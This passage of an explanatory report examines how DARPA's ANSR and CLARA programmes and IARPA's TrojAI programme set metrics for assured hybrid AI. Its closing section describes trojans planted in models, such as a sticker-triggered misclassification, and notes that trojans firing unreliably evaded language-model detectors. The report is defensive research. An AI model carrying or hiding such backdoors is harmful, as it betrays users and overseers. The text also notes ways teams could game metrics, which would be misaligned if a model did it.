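- The **region of no assurance** covers the situations in which the analysis cannot establish this.
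- The **expected mission region** covers the situations that the mission's specifications imply the drone will have to handle.

The teams were to make the assured region as large as possible relative to the expected mission region. A simple measure of success is the share of the mission region that lies inside the assured region.

Suppose the drone flies down the middle of a street *w* metres wide, and engineers have proved that a wind of *u* metres per second pushes it at most *u*/2 metres off course. The drone then stays at least *w*/2 − *u*/2 metres from the nearest wall. If the specification requires a clearance of *c* metres, the drone is in its assured region whenever *w*/2 − *u*/2 ≥ *c*, or *u* ≤ *w* − 2*c*. Let the mission region be streets 12 to 20 metres wide in winds of up to 10 metres per second, with every combination counting equally.

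| Required clearance | Strongest wind with assurance in a 12-metre street | Share of mission region assured |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 60% |
| 3 m | 6 m/s | 90% |
| 2 m | 8 m/s | 97.5% |
| 1 m | 10 m/s | 100% |

The drone is identical in every row. Relaxing the specification from five metres to one raises the assured share from 60% to 100% but weakens the guarantee. A drone that stays three metres from a wall will miss an unmapped balcony that sticks out 1.5 metres, while a drone allowed within one metre may hit it. Relaxing the specification can still be right, because five metres may have been an excessive margin and a drone that stays out of most narrow streets is not much use in an old city.

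DARPA also asked for ways to enlarge the assured region by changing the hybrid component instead of the specification. If a better controller halves the drift, to *u*/4, the five-metre rule covers 89% of the mission region instead of 60%. The drone flies better and engineers can guarantee more about it without weakening the rule, which is the kind of joint improvement DARPA hoped ANSR would produce.

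An easier way to get a good score is to shrink the mission. If commanders ban flights in winds above 2 metres per second, the original drone and five-metre rule cover the whole mission region, though neither has improved. A team that reports 95% coverage should therefore also report the specification and the mission region, because the figure means very little without them.

A region of no assurance is not necessarily dangerous. The proof assumes the worst possible gust, so it may fail where the drone would usually be fine. DARPA wanted the teams to estimate the risk in these regions so that operators could decide whether to accept it. For example, if engineers simulate 1,000 flights there without a crash, they can be about 95% confident that the chance of a crash is below 0.3% per flight, provided that the simulator is accurate and the flights are a fair sample. A commander might accept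 that risk to find a missing patrol but not for a routine survey.

The boundaries are harder to draw when the drone senses its surroundings with a camera. Suppose it flies under the three-metre rule in a wind of 9 metres per second and mistakes a 12-metre street for a 16-metre one. It would be within its assured region if the street were 16 metres wide, but in the real street the proof guarantees only 1.5 metres of clearance, and the drone does not detect that it has left the region. DARPA named the uncertainty in learned components as a fundamental difference between ANSR and traditional assurance. The specification can also change during a mission. If a commander adds a hospital that the drone must not approach, the teams' tools have to redraw the region.

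### From partial tasks to a live exercise

DARPA planned three phases over 48 months. The first phase, lasting 18 months, split the mission into three partial tasks for the teams to attempt in game-like environments and other simulations. In each task, the test setup handled some of the drone's work.

| Partial task | What the AI has to do | What the test provides |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Make safe, assured decisions about where to fly | Perfect perception |
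| Understanding | Recognise activities and interpret the situation | Safe flying guided by a person |
| Operating picture | Build the shared map and draw insights from it | Perfect perception and safe flying guided by a person |

Perfect perception means that the software receives the true position and identity of everything around it, which a simulator can supply but a camera cannot. This makes faults easier to find. If the drone hits a simulated crane despite receiving the crane's exact position, the fault is in the manoeuvre software.

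Success in the separate tasks is weaker evidence about the whole drone. Suppose the manoeuvre software succeeds on 95% of flights when perception is perfect, while the perception software is good enough on 90%. If the failures are independent and either one ruins the mission, the combined drone succeeds on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of flights. The real figure could be lower, because where the drone flies affects what it can see. A misread crane may send it to a spot with a worse view, where it makes another mistake, and the 95% figure doesn't account for this because it assumes perfect perception.

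The second phase, lasting 15 months, was to connect the three tasks so that the drone would see, decide and move without help. DARPA intended to measure how complete, accurate and timely the drone's map was, how much human effort the mission took and whether the assurance claims held up. The third phase, also lasting 15 months, was to include a live reconnaissance exercise at a military site, with feedback from soldiers. Each phase would end with a demonstration, and DARPA set numerical targets it could use to decide whether to continue funding.

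This is a natural order for a risky project, since crashes in a simulator do no physical damage. But the evidence a commander would care about most arrives last. If the live exercise exposes a fault in how the drone perceives real streets, the teams have little time or money left to repair it and prove their claims again.

It is unclear how far ANSR has got. DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on 5 January 2023, so the three phases would end in July 2024, October 2025 and January 2027. But it did not announce the teams until 25 September 2023. By then, Alvaro Velasquez had replaced Sandeep Neema, who launched the programme, as its manager. If the work began only in September 2023, the last two phases would end in about June 2026 and September 2027. On either schedule, ANSR should be in its live phase in October 2026.

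The budget suggests that the programme is winding down. Forecast International, drawing on the Pentagon's budget documents of June 2025, lists $9.6 million for the 2023 fiscal year, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026, about $47 million in total. SRI puts its own share at $5.4 million. Carchidi attributed the drop in 2026 partly to an administrative reorganisation and thought that the programme was probably close to completion, though this is his inference, not an announcement by DARPA. The drop fits a programme that is finishing on its original schedule, but it would also fit one that had scaled back its live exercise, since flying real aircraft on a military range is usually expensive.

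DARPA's web page on ANSR describes what the programme "seeks" and "hypothesizes", but reports no results or live exercise. The absence of results there doesn't mean ANSR has failed, especially as some of its teams need permission to publish. Papers by individual teams can show that their methods work on particular problems, but there is no public confirmation that the complete drone has flown its mission or that its assurance claims held true.

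### Three other designs

ANSR's design suits a funder who wants to know whether performance and assurance can improve together, because the teams can change both the drone and the evidence about it. But the design also makes the results hard to interpret. If the drone maps a district successfully, it may be unclear how much the hybrid algorithms contributed and how much STR's navigation software did. A live exercise also sets a conspicuous deadline, and a team short of time may be tempted to get the drone flying and leave the proof for later.

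A simpler design is to add assurance to existing systems. DARPA's earlier Assured Autonomy programme did this with verification tools, monitors and assurance cases. Engineers can easily see what the money bought by comparing the same system before and after the additions, and the methods may suit equipment that the military already owns. But this design can hide the underlying system's weaknesses. If a monitor keeps stopping a drone with poor camera software, the drone will have an excellent safety record, and the problem will show up only if somebody also counts the missions it failed to finish.

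Funders can also measure trust inside a programme whose main aim is capability. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, for example, developed AI for dogfighting and studied how far pilots trusted it. Researchers get an advanced system and realistic users without paying for a separate demonstration. But measuring trust this way may not show whether the trust is deserved. If pilots hand over control on nine flights out of ten, they may have judged the system well, or they may have happened to see it only when it performed well. To find out, researchers have to compare the pilots' trust with the system's reliability in the same conditions, which requires the evidence that an assurance programme would have produced.

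The last design, used by CLARA, has no shared demonstration platform such as a drone. Grosof presented CLARA as exploratory research into new foundations. At workshops and hackathons, its teams test whether their tools work together. The example problems reported by Military & Aerospace Electronics include supply chains and treatment decisions for patients with several conditions. This design makes it easier to compare methods, and a broken sensor or cancelled flight cannot distort the results. However, a method can do well without meeting the constraints of a real system. For example, a planner that needs 40 minutes to prove that a route is safe might be excellent for planning next month's deliveries but useless to a drone with 20 minutes of battery left.

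## How are milestones written for hybrid AI?

A milestone for a hybrid system has to cover both what the system can do and how much evidence supports it. The funder also has to decide what happens when a team meets one requirement but not the other. CLARA relies on its milestones more than ANSR does, because it has no drone flights to show whether a system meets both aims. In both programmes, small differences in a milestone's wording can decide whether a system passes.

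### What DARPA pays a CLARA team to do

DARPA solicited CLARA in February 2026 as a "Disruption Opportunity". According to DARPA's *What is a Disruption Opportunity?*, these awards mostly go to small, high-risk efforts. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), which sets the general rules for the awards, says they are meant to find out whether an idea is feasible and whether the area is ready for more investment. Each CLARA team can receive up to $2 million across a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase, little more than a third of what SRI reports for its part in ANSR.

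The schedule in Grosof's slides has milestones every quarter, along with six workshops and two hackathons. Teams start with theory and early software, move on to experiments and demonstrations, and deliver a suite of software in each phase. DARPA wants the software to be open source and strongly prefers open data, which would let outsiders repeat at least some of the tests.

DARPA pays a fixed sum for each milestone a team completes. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the agency ties these payments to demonstrations, reports and attendance at events. A team that runs a planned experiment and reports a disappointing error rate may therefore be paid even if it misses the performance target. This suits risky research, because teams paid only for success would have reason to choose easy problems or play down bad results. But it also means that completed milestones mainly show that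 the teams did the work.

DARPA (2026) amended the solicitation to move the expected start to 22 June 2026. On that schedule the first phase ends in September 2027 and the second in June 2028, so the teams would have finished only their first quarter by early October 2026. DARPA had told bidders that the number of awards would depend on the quality of the proposals and the money available, and there appears to be no public list of the winners. No results have been published, so CLARA's targets are so far evidence only of what DARPA wants hybrid AI to do.

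### CLARA's six metrics

Five of CLARA's metrics apply to the teams that develop hybrid methods, and the sixth applies to whoever builds the software library that connects those methods. The table's baseline is what Grosof calls the state of the art.

| Metric | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability without loss of performance | Fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the baseline | The same |
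| Kinds of technique combined | At least two: one learning, one reasoning | At least three: two learning, one reasoning |
| Computing time | Polynomial for inference | Polynomial for inference and training |
| Reliability on the combined task | Above the baseline | Above the baseline |
| Training data needed for a new task | No target | Less than the baseline |
| Integration of all the teams' tools (library only) | Evaluator's own test patterns and scoring guide | The same |

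Suppose a team builds a system that recommends drugs for patients with several illnesses. A neural network uses a patient's records to estimate how well their kidneys work, and a set of rules lists which drugs conflict and which strain the kidneys.

To be fully verifiable, the system must automatically prove each recommendation. Grosof wants the proof method to be sound, meaning it never proves something that doesn't follow from the premises, and complete, meaning it can prove everything that does. He also lists approximation, so teams may be able to use approximate proofs if they can say how far off the proofs might be. The system's error rate must also be no higher than the baseline. If existing software recommends the wrong drug for 8% of test patients, the new system may do so for at most 8%. Without this condition, a team could make proofs easier by building a system so simple that it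 gave worse advice.

People also have to be able to read the proofs, so Grosof limits how far each explanation can "unfold". Unfolding a conclusion means replacing it with the statements that support it. "Avoid drug X" might unfold into "the kidneys are weak", "drug X strains the kidneys" and "drug Y would work as well", and a doctor could then unfold "the kidneys are weak" into test results. The limit of ten items appears to apply to each step, not to the whole proof, so a proof with four levels could contain 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 items. A doctor who followed one doubtful line through all four levels would read at most 40 of them. The limit helps people track down a suspected error, but checking the whole proof by hand could still take days.

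The targets for combining techniques and for computing time address two weaknesses in earlier work. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, DARPA believes some existing systems give hope that reasoning can be built into learning, but that they aren't yet widely applicable or computationally efficient enough.

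A team can pass the first phase by combining one kind of learning with one kind of reasoning, such as the neural network and the drug rules. In the second phase it has to add another kind of learning, perhaps a decision tree. The count depends on how DARPA classifies techniques. A large language model, for example, counts as a type of neural network. Bayesian logic programs, which are rules with probabilities attached, can be used for reasoning or learning, and DARPA's first amendment distinguished the two uses. Without that distinction, a team might have counted one component twice. Even a correct count doesn't show that the extra component improves the system.

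Computing time is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. Exponential time, such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, grows much faster. With 60 facts about a patient and a computer that performs a billion steps per second, a method that needs *n*<sup>3</sup> steps takes about 0.2 milliseconds, while one that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps takes about 37 years. A method that needs *n*<sup>10</sup> steps is also polynomial, but it would take 19 years. Grosof's definition also allows either worst-case or average time, so a method might qualify on average and still be very slow for an unusual patient. The first-phase target covers inference, in which a trained system produces an answer, and the second phase adds training.

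One of Grosof's suggestions for saving time is to let the reasoner answer "undefined" to selected questions. This can be sensible, since a doctor can take over, but it complicates the error rate. Suppose the drug system would be wrong about 10 of 100 patients if it answered for all of them, but it answers "undefined" for 15, including 8 of those 10. It is then wrong about 2 of the 85 patients it answers for, or 2.4%. If the evaluator counts every "undefined" as an error, the rate is 17%. The first rate easily beats the 8% baseline and the second badly misses it, so the evaluator needs to decide how to count "undefined" answers before the test.

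Reliability covers correct decisions, including those about unusual cases. Grosof expects to measure it by the "area under the ROC curve" or something similar. If the drug system gives each prescription a danger score, this number is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prescription scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The number depends only on the ranking, so halving every score wouldn't change it, even though doctors would then see a 90% danger reported as 45%. The system also has to beat the baseline on this measure, whereas matching it is enough for the error rate. Grosof sets no minimum margin, so 0.901 would beat 0.900, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

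The last target for the method developers measures how many training examples the system needs to reach a given level of competence on a new task. If the baseline needs 10,000 patient records, a CLARA system must reach the same level with fewer. According to Grosof's slides, users will be able to enter knowledge in other forms, such as rules. A team could replace 8,000 records with 300 rules that took three doctors a month to write. That may be worthwhile where records are scarce, as they often are in war, but the metric counts only the records and leaves out the work of writing the rules.

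Grosof classifies verifiability, reliability and training data as assurance. In the sense used here, only verifiability directly concerns evidence about how the system will behave. Reliability (making correct decisions) and learning from fewer examples are capabilities, although test results about correct decisions can also serve as evidence. So if DARPA later reports that a team met most of its "assurance" targets, the team may have met those for reliability and training data without producing adequate proofs.

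CLARA's metrics also leave out some properties that other researchers include in assurance. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) tested hybrid models, built with a software library called Scallop, on image and audio tasks. The tests covered resistance to adversarial inputs, calibration, equal performance for different users and whether the models' solutions were clear enough for people to catch bad ones. The hybrids provided more assurance in some cases, including some involving arithmetic, but not in all of them. A CLARA system might meet every target in the table and still be easy for an adversary to fool.

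### Joint gates and weighted scores

A funder can combine several targets in two main ways. Under a joint gate, a system has to meet every threshold. Under a weighted score, the funder multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products, so a strong result on one target can offset a weak result on another.

Suppose three teams build drug systems. The joint gate requires a proof for every answer and at least the baseline accuracy, which is 80% here. The weighted score averages the percentage of answers with a proof and the percentage accuracy, and its pass mark is 91.

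| System | Answers with a proof | Accuracy | Joint gate | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% weight on proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system | 88% | 96% | Fail | 92.0, pass | 90.4, fail |
| Fully proved system | 100% | 81% | Pass | 90.5, fail | 94.3, pass |
| Near miss | 100% | 79% | Fail | 89.5, fail | 93.7, pass |

With equal weights, the accurate system passes and the fully proved system fails. For the same systems, the joint gate reverses both results. So does putting more weight on proof, but that also lets the near miss pass.

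A joint gate suits a programme whose central claim is that hybrid AI can improve assurance without reducing capability. A weighted score would let a team pass with very accurate software that lacks proofs for one answer in eight. Those answers may well concern the most complicated patients, for whom a doctor most wants a proof. The weights also fix how much accuracy can make up for missing proofs, in this case one point for one point, and there is rarely a good argument for any particular rate.

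But joint gates reject near misses, and they get harder to pass as the funder adds targets. If a team has an 80% chance of meeting each target and the chances are independent, it has a 41% chance of meeting all four first-phase targets for method developers, and a 33% chance of meeting all five in the second phase. The thresholds are also guesses that officials made before the research began. The system with 79% accuracy may contain the best idea in the programme, but a funder who applied the gate mechanically would drop it over one percentage point. One compromise is to set minimum levels for both aims, low enough to allow for uncertainty, and then use a score to compare the systems that meet them.

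DARPA has not promised to make CLARA teams meet every target, although the program's table suggests such a requirement by giving each metric its own threshold and no weights for combining them. DARPA's general rules allow it to fund the second phase depending on the outcome of the first and the money available, without requiring a team to have met every target. In the ANSR solicitation, DARPA likewise wrote that the metrics "may" serve as the basis for judging whether progress justifies more funding. Officials can therefore keep funding a team that narrowly misses a target, or one that has impressive software but poor evidence.

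DARPA chooses the teams using something closer to a weighted score. It ranks its criteria by importance, with scientific and technical merit first, then contribution to DARPA's mission, then price. It gives no numerical weights, so reviewers must judge how much technical promise makes up for, say, an uncertain military use.

### ANSR's targets of ten times better and less than 5% worse

DARPA set two broad numerical targets for ANSR. Performance should improve about tenfold over current baselines. The system should also lose less than 5% of its performance when the red team changes a scenario, for example by altering the types of vehicle in a scene or how they move.

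The tenfold target could apply to errors, but not to accuracy, because DARPA projected that existing systems would recognise objects with 60% accuracy, and ten times that is 600%. A tenfold reduction in errors would cut the error rate for object recognition from 40% to 4%. For activity recognition, DARPA put existing accuracy at 30 to 40% or less. If it were 35%, the error rate would have to fall from 65% to 6.5%, which would raise accuracy to 93.5%. The target might also apply to human effort, which DARPA planned to measure too. Cutting the work of surveying a district from ten operator-hours to one would be a tenfold improvement even if the finished map were no more accurate.

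The 5% target is ambiguous too. The table shows four imaginary drones and the percentage of vehicles each identifies correctly.

| Drone | Original scenario | Changed scenario | Points lost | Relative loss | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 76.5 | 3.5 | 4.4% | 17.5% |
| Moderate | 60 | 56.5 | 3.5 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Poor | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Upgraded | 90 | 80 | 10 | 11.1% | 100% |

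The good and moderate drones both lose 3.5 points. Both pass if "below 5%" means percentage points, but only the good drone passes if it means relative loss (the points lost divided by the original score). Measured by the percentage increase in errors, the good drone looks worse than the moderate one because it started with fewer errors.

The poor drone misses six out of ten vehicles in both scenarios, so its performance doesn't degrade. Perhaps it recognises only large trucks in full view, which it can do anywhere. The upgraded drone is better than the good drone in both scenarios, but it fails the 5% test because it improved more in the original scenario than in the changed one. A team that cared only about the test could pass by making the upgraded drone worse in the original scenario.

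A funder can avoid both results by setting a minimum score in the changed scenario and reporting the loss separately. With a minimum of 75, the good and upgraded drones pass and the other two fail. ANSR's tenfold target could help, since a drone with a tenth of the baseline's errors cannot be poor in the original scenario. But the 5% test would still penalise a drone for improving unevenly.

Averages can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the good drone, which scores 80 in the original scenario, faces ten variations. It scores 79 in nine of them and 50 in the tenth, where the streets are full of cranes. The average is 76.1, a relative loss of 4.9%, so the drone passes. But an enemy who knew about the cranes could deliberately choose the tenth scenario. For adversarial tests, a limit on the loss in the worst variation would be more informative, though it would still depend on how hard the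 red team had searched for failures.

### Who sets the baseline, and what if it moves?

Most targets for CLARA bidders depend on a baseline that the bidders propose. DARPA told them to supply an unclassified set of problems, data for training and testing, and benchmarks that show how well existing methods perform. At least one benchmark had to come with two or more existing learning and reasoning models. Bidders also had to say how much training data the existing methods need. According to Grosof's slides, however, the team and evaluator identify the baseline for the error rate together.

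Researchers who know a field are well placed to find its best existing methods, but they benefit from missing one because a weaker baseline is easier to beat. Suppose a published drug system makes errors for 12% of patients and a less well-known one for 7%. A new system with a 10% error rate would pass only if it were compared with the first. DARPA could reject a proposal for using a weak baseline, and competition for awards gives bidders some reason to choose a credible one. Once the research has started, the evaluator is the main safeguard, so it needs to search for stronger baselines as well as check the team's arithmetic.

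The results are also hard to compare because the teams choose different problems. One team's 2% improvement over its baseline on medical decisions could be more impressive than another's 20% improvement on supply chains. ANSR's evaluator has more control over baselines, although DARPA proposed a remotely piloted drone with the best available machine learning as a starting comparison.

Baselines can also change during a project. Suppose existing drug systems had an 8% error rate when a CLARA team wrote its proposal in April 2026. The team reaches 7% by September 2027, but a commercial system has meanwhile reached 5%. The team passes against the original baseline but fails against the current one. Reviewers need the original baseline to judge whether the team achieved what it promised, and the current one to judge whether anyone should prefer the result to what they can buy.

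If the hybrid system includes a commercial model, the learned component is also worth testing without the added reasoning. DARPA allows teams to use large language models, and a team might replace an old one with a newer one halfway through the programme. If the newer model has a 6% error rate by itself and the hybrid has 7%, the improvement since the proposal came from the company's new model, and the added reasoning made the advice slightly worse. The hybrid might still be worth having for its proofs, but the team could not claim that verification had not reduced accuracy.

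CLARA's joint target requires teams to produce proofs and match the error rate of existing systems. When commercial models improve, the error rate becomes harder to match, but the requirement for proofs stays the same. A team may then miss the target even though its methods for producing proofs have improved as planned. If DARPA reported only that the team missed the target, readers might wrongly conclude that the assurance research had failed.

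A fixed baseline becomes more outdated the longer a programme runs. DARPA took ANSR's baseline for activity recognition from 2020 benchmarks, about six years before the programme's live phase. Suppose the error rate for object recognition was 40% at the start and ordinary progress has since halved it to 20%. A drone with a 4% error rate would meet a tenfold target against the old baseline, but would be only five times better than current systems. A tenfold improvement on current systems would require an error rate of 2%.

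Constantly updating the target would be unfair to a team on fixed payments, since a competitor's product launch could turn completed work into a failure. It would be sensible to freeze the baseline for payments and update it when officials decide whether to fund the next phase. The final report should compare the results with both the frozen and updated baselines, with dates. DARPA amended the CLARA solicitation twice, but neither amendment changed the numerical targets or set a rule for updating baselines. The second changed only the list of attachments (DARPA, 2026).

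### What the hackathons add

CLARA's hackathons partly serve to catch teams that do well only on problems they picked themselves. The evaluator writes the scenario, and each team has to solve it with the shared software library, potentially using every other team's tools. In Grosof's example, the scenario is a "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons. The software has to recognise and track targets, check which weapons are available, apply the rules of engagement, choose a target and a weapon, and decide whether to attack again. Neural networks might recognise the targets, while logic programs check the rules.

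Combining tools can reveal faults that don't appear when teams test them separately. Grosof's examples of safeguards include a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Suppose one team's recogniser assigns a 30% probability to a nearby vehicle being a school bus, but another team's rule checker accepts only "true" or "false". If the software between them turns every probability below 50% into "false", the checker will correctly prove from its premises that the attack is allowed. Each tool has worked as its developers intended, but the combined system has failed to account for a serious risk. A good hackathon scenario would include cases like this.

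A bidder worried that teams would tailor their methods to the evaluator's chosen scenarios. DARPA replied that hackathon performance is only part of one of the six metrics, and that most of the others depend on the teams' own problems. That reduces the risk of tailoring, but it also limits how far the hackathons can correct for teams choosing easy problems. The evaluator will also develop the scenarios in consultation with the teams, which makes it more likely that the tools can at least run together but gives the teams time to prepare for a test that would be more informative as a surprise. Grosof expects the tools and library to be judged largely pass or fail on how well they work, so the judging may not distinguish a tool that barely works from one that works well.

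The financial incentive is small. Teams earn money for attending, but only the best method team at each hackathon gets a prize, and the two prizes total at most $60,000, or 3% of a team's maximum award. A team that spends a month making its tool easy for others to use may therefore mostly be helping a rival to win. Another bidder pointed out that a winner-takes-all prize does little to encourage teams to use each other's work, and suggested giving credit to the developers of any components in the winning system. DARPA said it might consider such credit but would emphasise simplicity.

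## Why is assurance harder to measure than capability?

One successful flight shows that a drone can map a city district, but not that it will avoid buildings next time, because an assurance claim also covers flights that nobody has made. Capability claims about reliability also need repeated tests, but usually far fewer. About 100 flights are enough to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points, which may be all a funder needs to choose between two drones. That margin is too wide for a crash rate, since a commander may need to know whether the drone crashes once in 100 flights or once in 1,000.

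### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the drone has the same chance *p* of crashing on every flight, and the flights are independent. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a crash is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the crash rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the drone crashes less than once in 1,000 flights, engineers need about 3,000 flights without a crash. If the drone crashes once, they need about 4,700 flights in total.

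*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths can only rule out a death rate above about 5%.

The test is also hard on good systems. The table shows how likely different drones are to complete 3,000 flights without a crash.

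| True crash rate | Chance of 3,000 clean flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 95% |

A drone that crashes on average once in 2,000 flights is twice as safe as a target of one crash in 1,000, but it would fail a test requiring 3,000 flights without a crash nearly four times out of five. If engineers change the software after flight 2,500, the earlier flights are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different drone.

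Upper bounds can also mislead people who treat them as estimates. Suppose an old drone crashes on 1% of its flights, and a new one has flown 100 times without a crash. The rule of three gives the new drone a bound of 3%, so an official who compares 3% with 1% will keep the old one. But if every crash rate seemed equally likely before the tests, the new drone's expected rate is 1/102, about the same as the old drone's. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the information available, including what people knew before the tests. If engineers judge that simulations are worth 2,000 clean flights, they need only 1,000 real ones instead of 3,000, but most of the assurance then depends on their judgement of the simulator.

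According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Test flights easily break both conditions. If the 3,000 flights consist of 100 along each of 30 streets, and the street alone determines whether the drone crashes, the repeat flights add no information. Engineers then have only 30 trials, and the drone could always crash on up to about 10% of the city's streets.

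Changing conditions can weaken the bound just as much. If all 3,000 flights took place in dry weather, they bound the crash rate at 0.1% in dry weather but provide no bound for snow. Suppose a tenth of the army's flights will be in snow. In the worst case, the drone crashes on every snow flight, so the bound on the overall crash rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10%. Engineers may have good reasons to expect fewer crashes, but those reasons must come from evidence other than the 3,000 flights.

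### What proof adds and where it stops

A proof can cover flights that nobody has tested. Suppose the drone approaches a wall at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and then slows down by *a* metres per second every second. It travels *vt* metres before braking and *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*a* metres while braking, so it stops in time if its controller always starts to react when the wall is more than *vt* + *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*a* metres away. This is true for every speed and distance in the model, while 3,000 test flights could sample only a few of the combinations.

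A safety guarantee applies only within the model and specification it is based on. A drone travelling at 8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking deceleration of 4 m/s², needs 12 metres to stop. If a weak battery reduces the deceleration to 3 m/s², the drone needs 14.7 metres, so it will hit a wall if it starts reacting 13 metres away. The same limits apply to ANSR's assured regions, where an analysis guarantees safe behaviour.

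The calculation also assumes that the drone knows how far away the wall is. A camera and a neural network usually have to supply such facts, and engineers need the network largely because nobody can write complete rules for what it should recognise. Complete rules for pedestrians would have to determine, for every possible image, whether it shows one. They would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and a person in a wheelchair, but exclude a life-size poster of a person.

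Engineers can instead prove something narrower, for example that the network gives the same answer for a particular photograph when no pixel changes by more than 1%. The proof covers an enormous number of altered images, but it doesn't show that the original answer was right. It also depends on how change is measured. A small black sticker may alter less than a thousandth of the pixels, but it alters them by far more than 1%, so the proof doesn't apply. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) describes the same weakness in a promising method of training networks to resist small changes. The method is designed to work against any attack that stays within the chosen limit, but attacks that alter the image in other ways can still fool the network.

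Engineers therefore rely mostly on testing for perception. Even with a perfect proof for the controller and 3,000 tests of the camera software without a failure, the best bound they can put on the whole drone's failure rate is about 1 in 1,000.

### TrojAI and hidden behaviour

An opponent makes testing harder still by choosing the conditions. Suppose a security tool misses 1 in 100 kinds of attack. A tester who picks attacks at random will report that it stops about 99% of them. An attacker with a copy of the tool can privately try 300 kinds, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and then use only that one. By the rule of three, about 3/*p* attempts give a 95% chance of finding a weakness that affects a fraction *p* of attacks.

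IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020, tested tools for finding "trojans", hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a model. For example, a drone's vehicle recogniser might work normally except that it classifies any truck with a particular yellow sticker as a bus. Ordinary tests won't reveal this unless one happens to include the sticker.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the tests worked. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models handled images, language, simulated games and cybersecurity, and the largest had nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The research teams' software had to estimate the probability that each model contained a trojan.

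In each round, NIST published some of the models for the teams to learn from and withheld the rest for testing. The teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it on machines cut off from the internet. With the test models, researchers could have examined them by hand, and the programme wanted automatic detectors. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might also have tuned their software to the test by trial and error. NIST kept a second withheld set to check for this. In the image round where the evaluators checked, scores on the two withheld sets were similar, so the teams do not seem to have tuned their software this way.

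TrojAI had trouble with its first metric, cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln *q* to a detector that assigns probability *q* to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.69 if a detector assigns 50% to each answer, 2.3 if it assigns 90% to the wrong one, and 6.9 if it assigns 99.9% to the wrong one. The early detectors often gave the right verdict with a poorly calibrated probability, so the teams spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve, which CLARA also plans to use. This measure depends only on how well a detector ranks models with trojans above clean ones.

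Detectors that did well in one round often did not do well in another. When the evaluators tested detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, one team's detectors did poorly despite having done well in their own round. Another team's detectors transferred better as the programme went on, which Reese and colleagues count as a success. Moving from images to language took substantial new work even when the general technique stayed the same.

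In a 2024 round on large language models, four teams had detectors with perfect scores. The evaluators then tried them on 12 other models whose trojans responded to their triggers less than 95% of the time, and some of the scores fell sharply, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. Such a trojan may still suit an attacker, since one that works half the time can do damage if many people use the model. In an earlier round on question answering, the same sort of change had made little difference, with a median drop of less than 0.05, so nobody could have predicted from the perfect scores whether they would fall sharply or barely change.

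Those perfect scores also came from a withheld set of only 12 models. If half of them had trojans, a detector that caught all six could still miss up to 39% of similar trojans, by the same calculation as for the clean flights. (With so few trials, the shortcut 3/*n* is too rough.)

The way the evaluators planted a trojan could also affect how easy it was to find. In a separate study of language models, they trained simple classifiers called linear probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether a trojan was active. The probes scored 0.998 on average when the evaluators had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. A programme that planted trojans only the first way would have reported almost perfect detection.

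Another difficulty was deciding what counted as a trojan. Clean models sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as associating grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Flagging such a model was marked as a false alarm, even though the detector may have found a real weakness. The evaluators tried to reduce the overlap between these flaws and trojans by making their models accurate and resistant to manipulated inputs, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

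False alarms would matter more in use, because trojans are probably much rarer outside the test. Suppose a detector catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. In a test where half the models have trojans, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 1 model in 1,000 has a trojan, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, even though its ROC score is the same. A buyer who then threw away every flagged model would lose about 50 clean models for each trojan caught.

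From 2022 the programme also worked on removing trojans. It scored each attempt by multiplying the proportional reduction in the trojan's success rate by the share of its ordinary performance that the model kept. If a repair cuts the trojan's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 60% to 54%, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In one published snapshot of the language-model results, the best score was 0.52.

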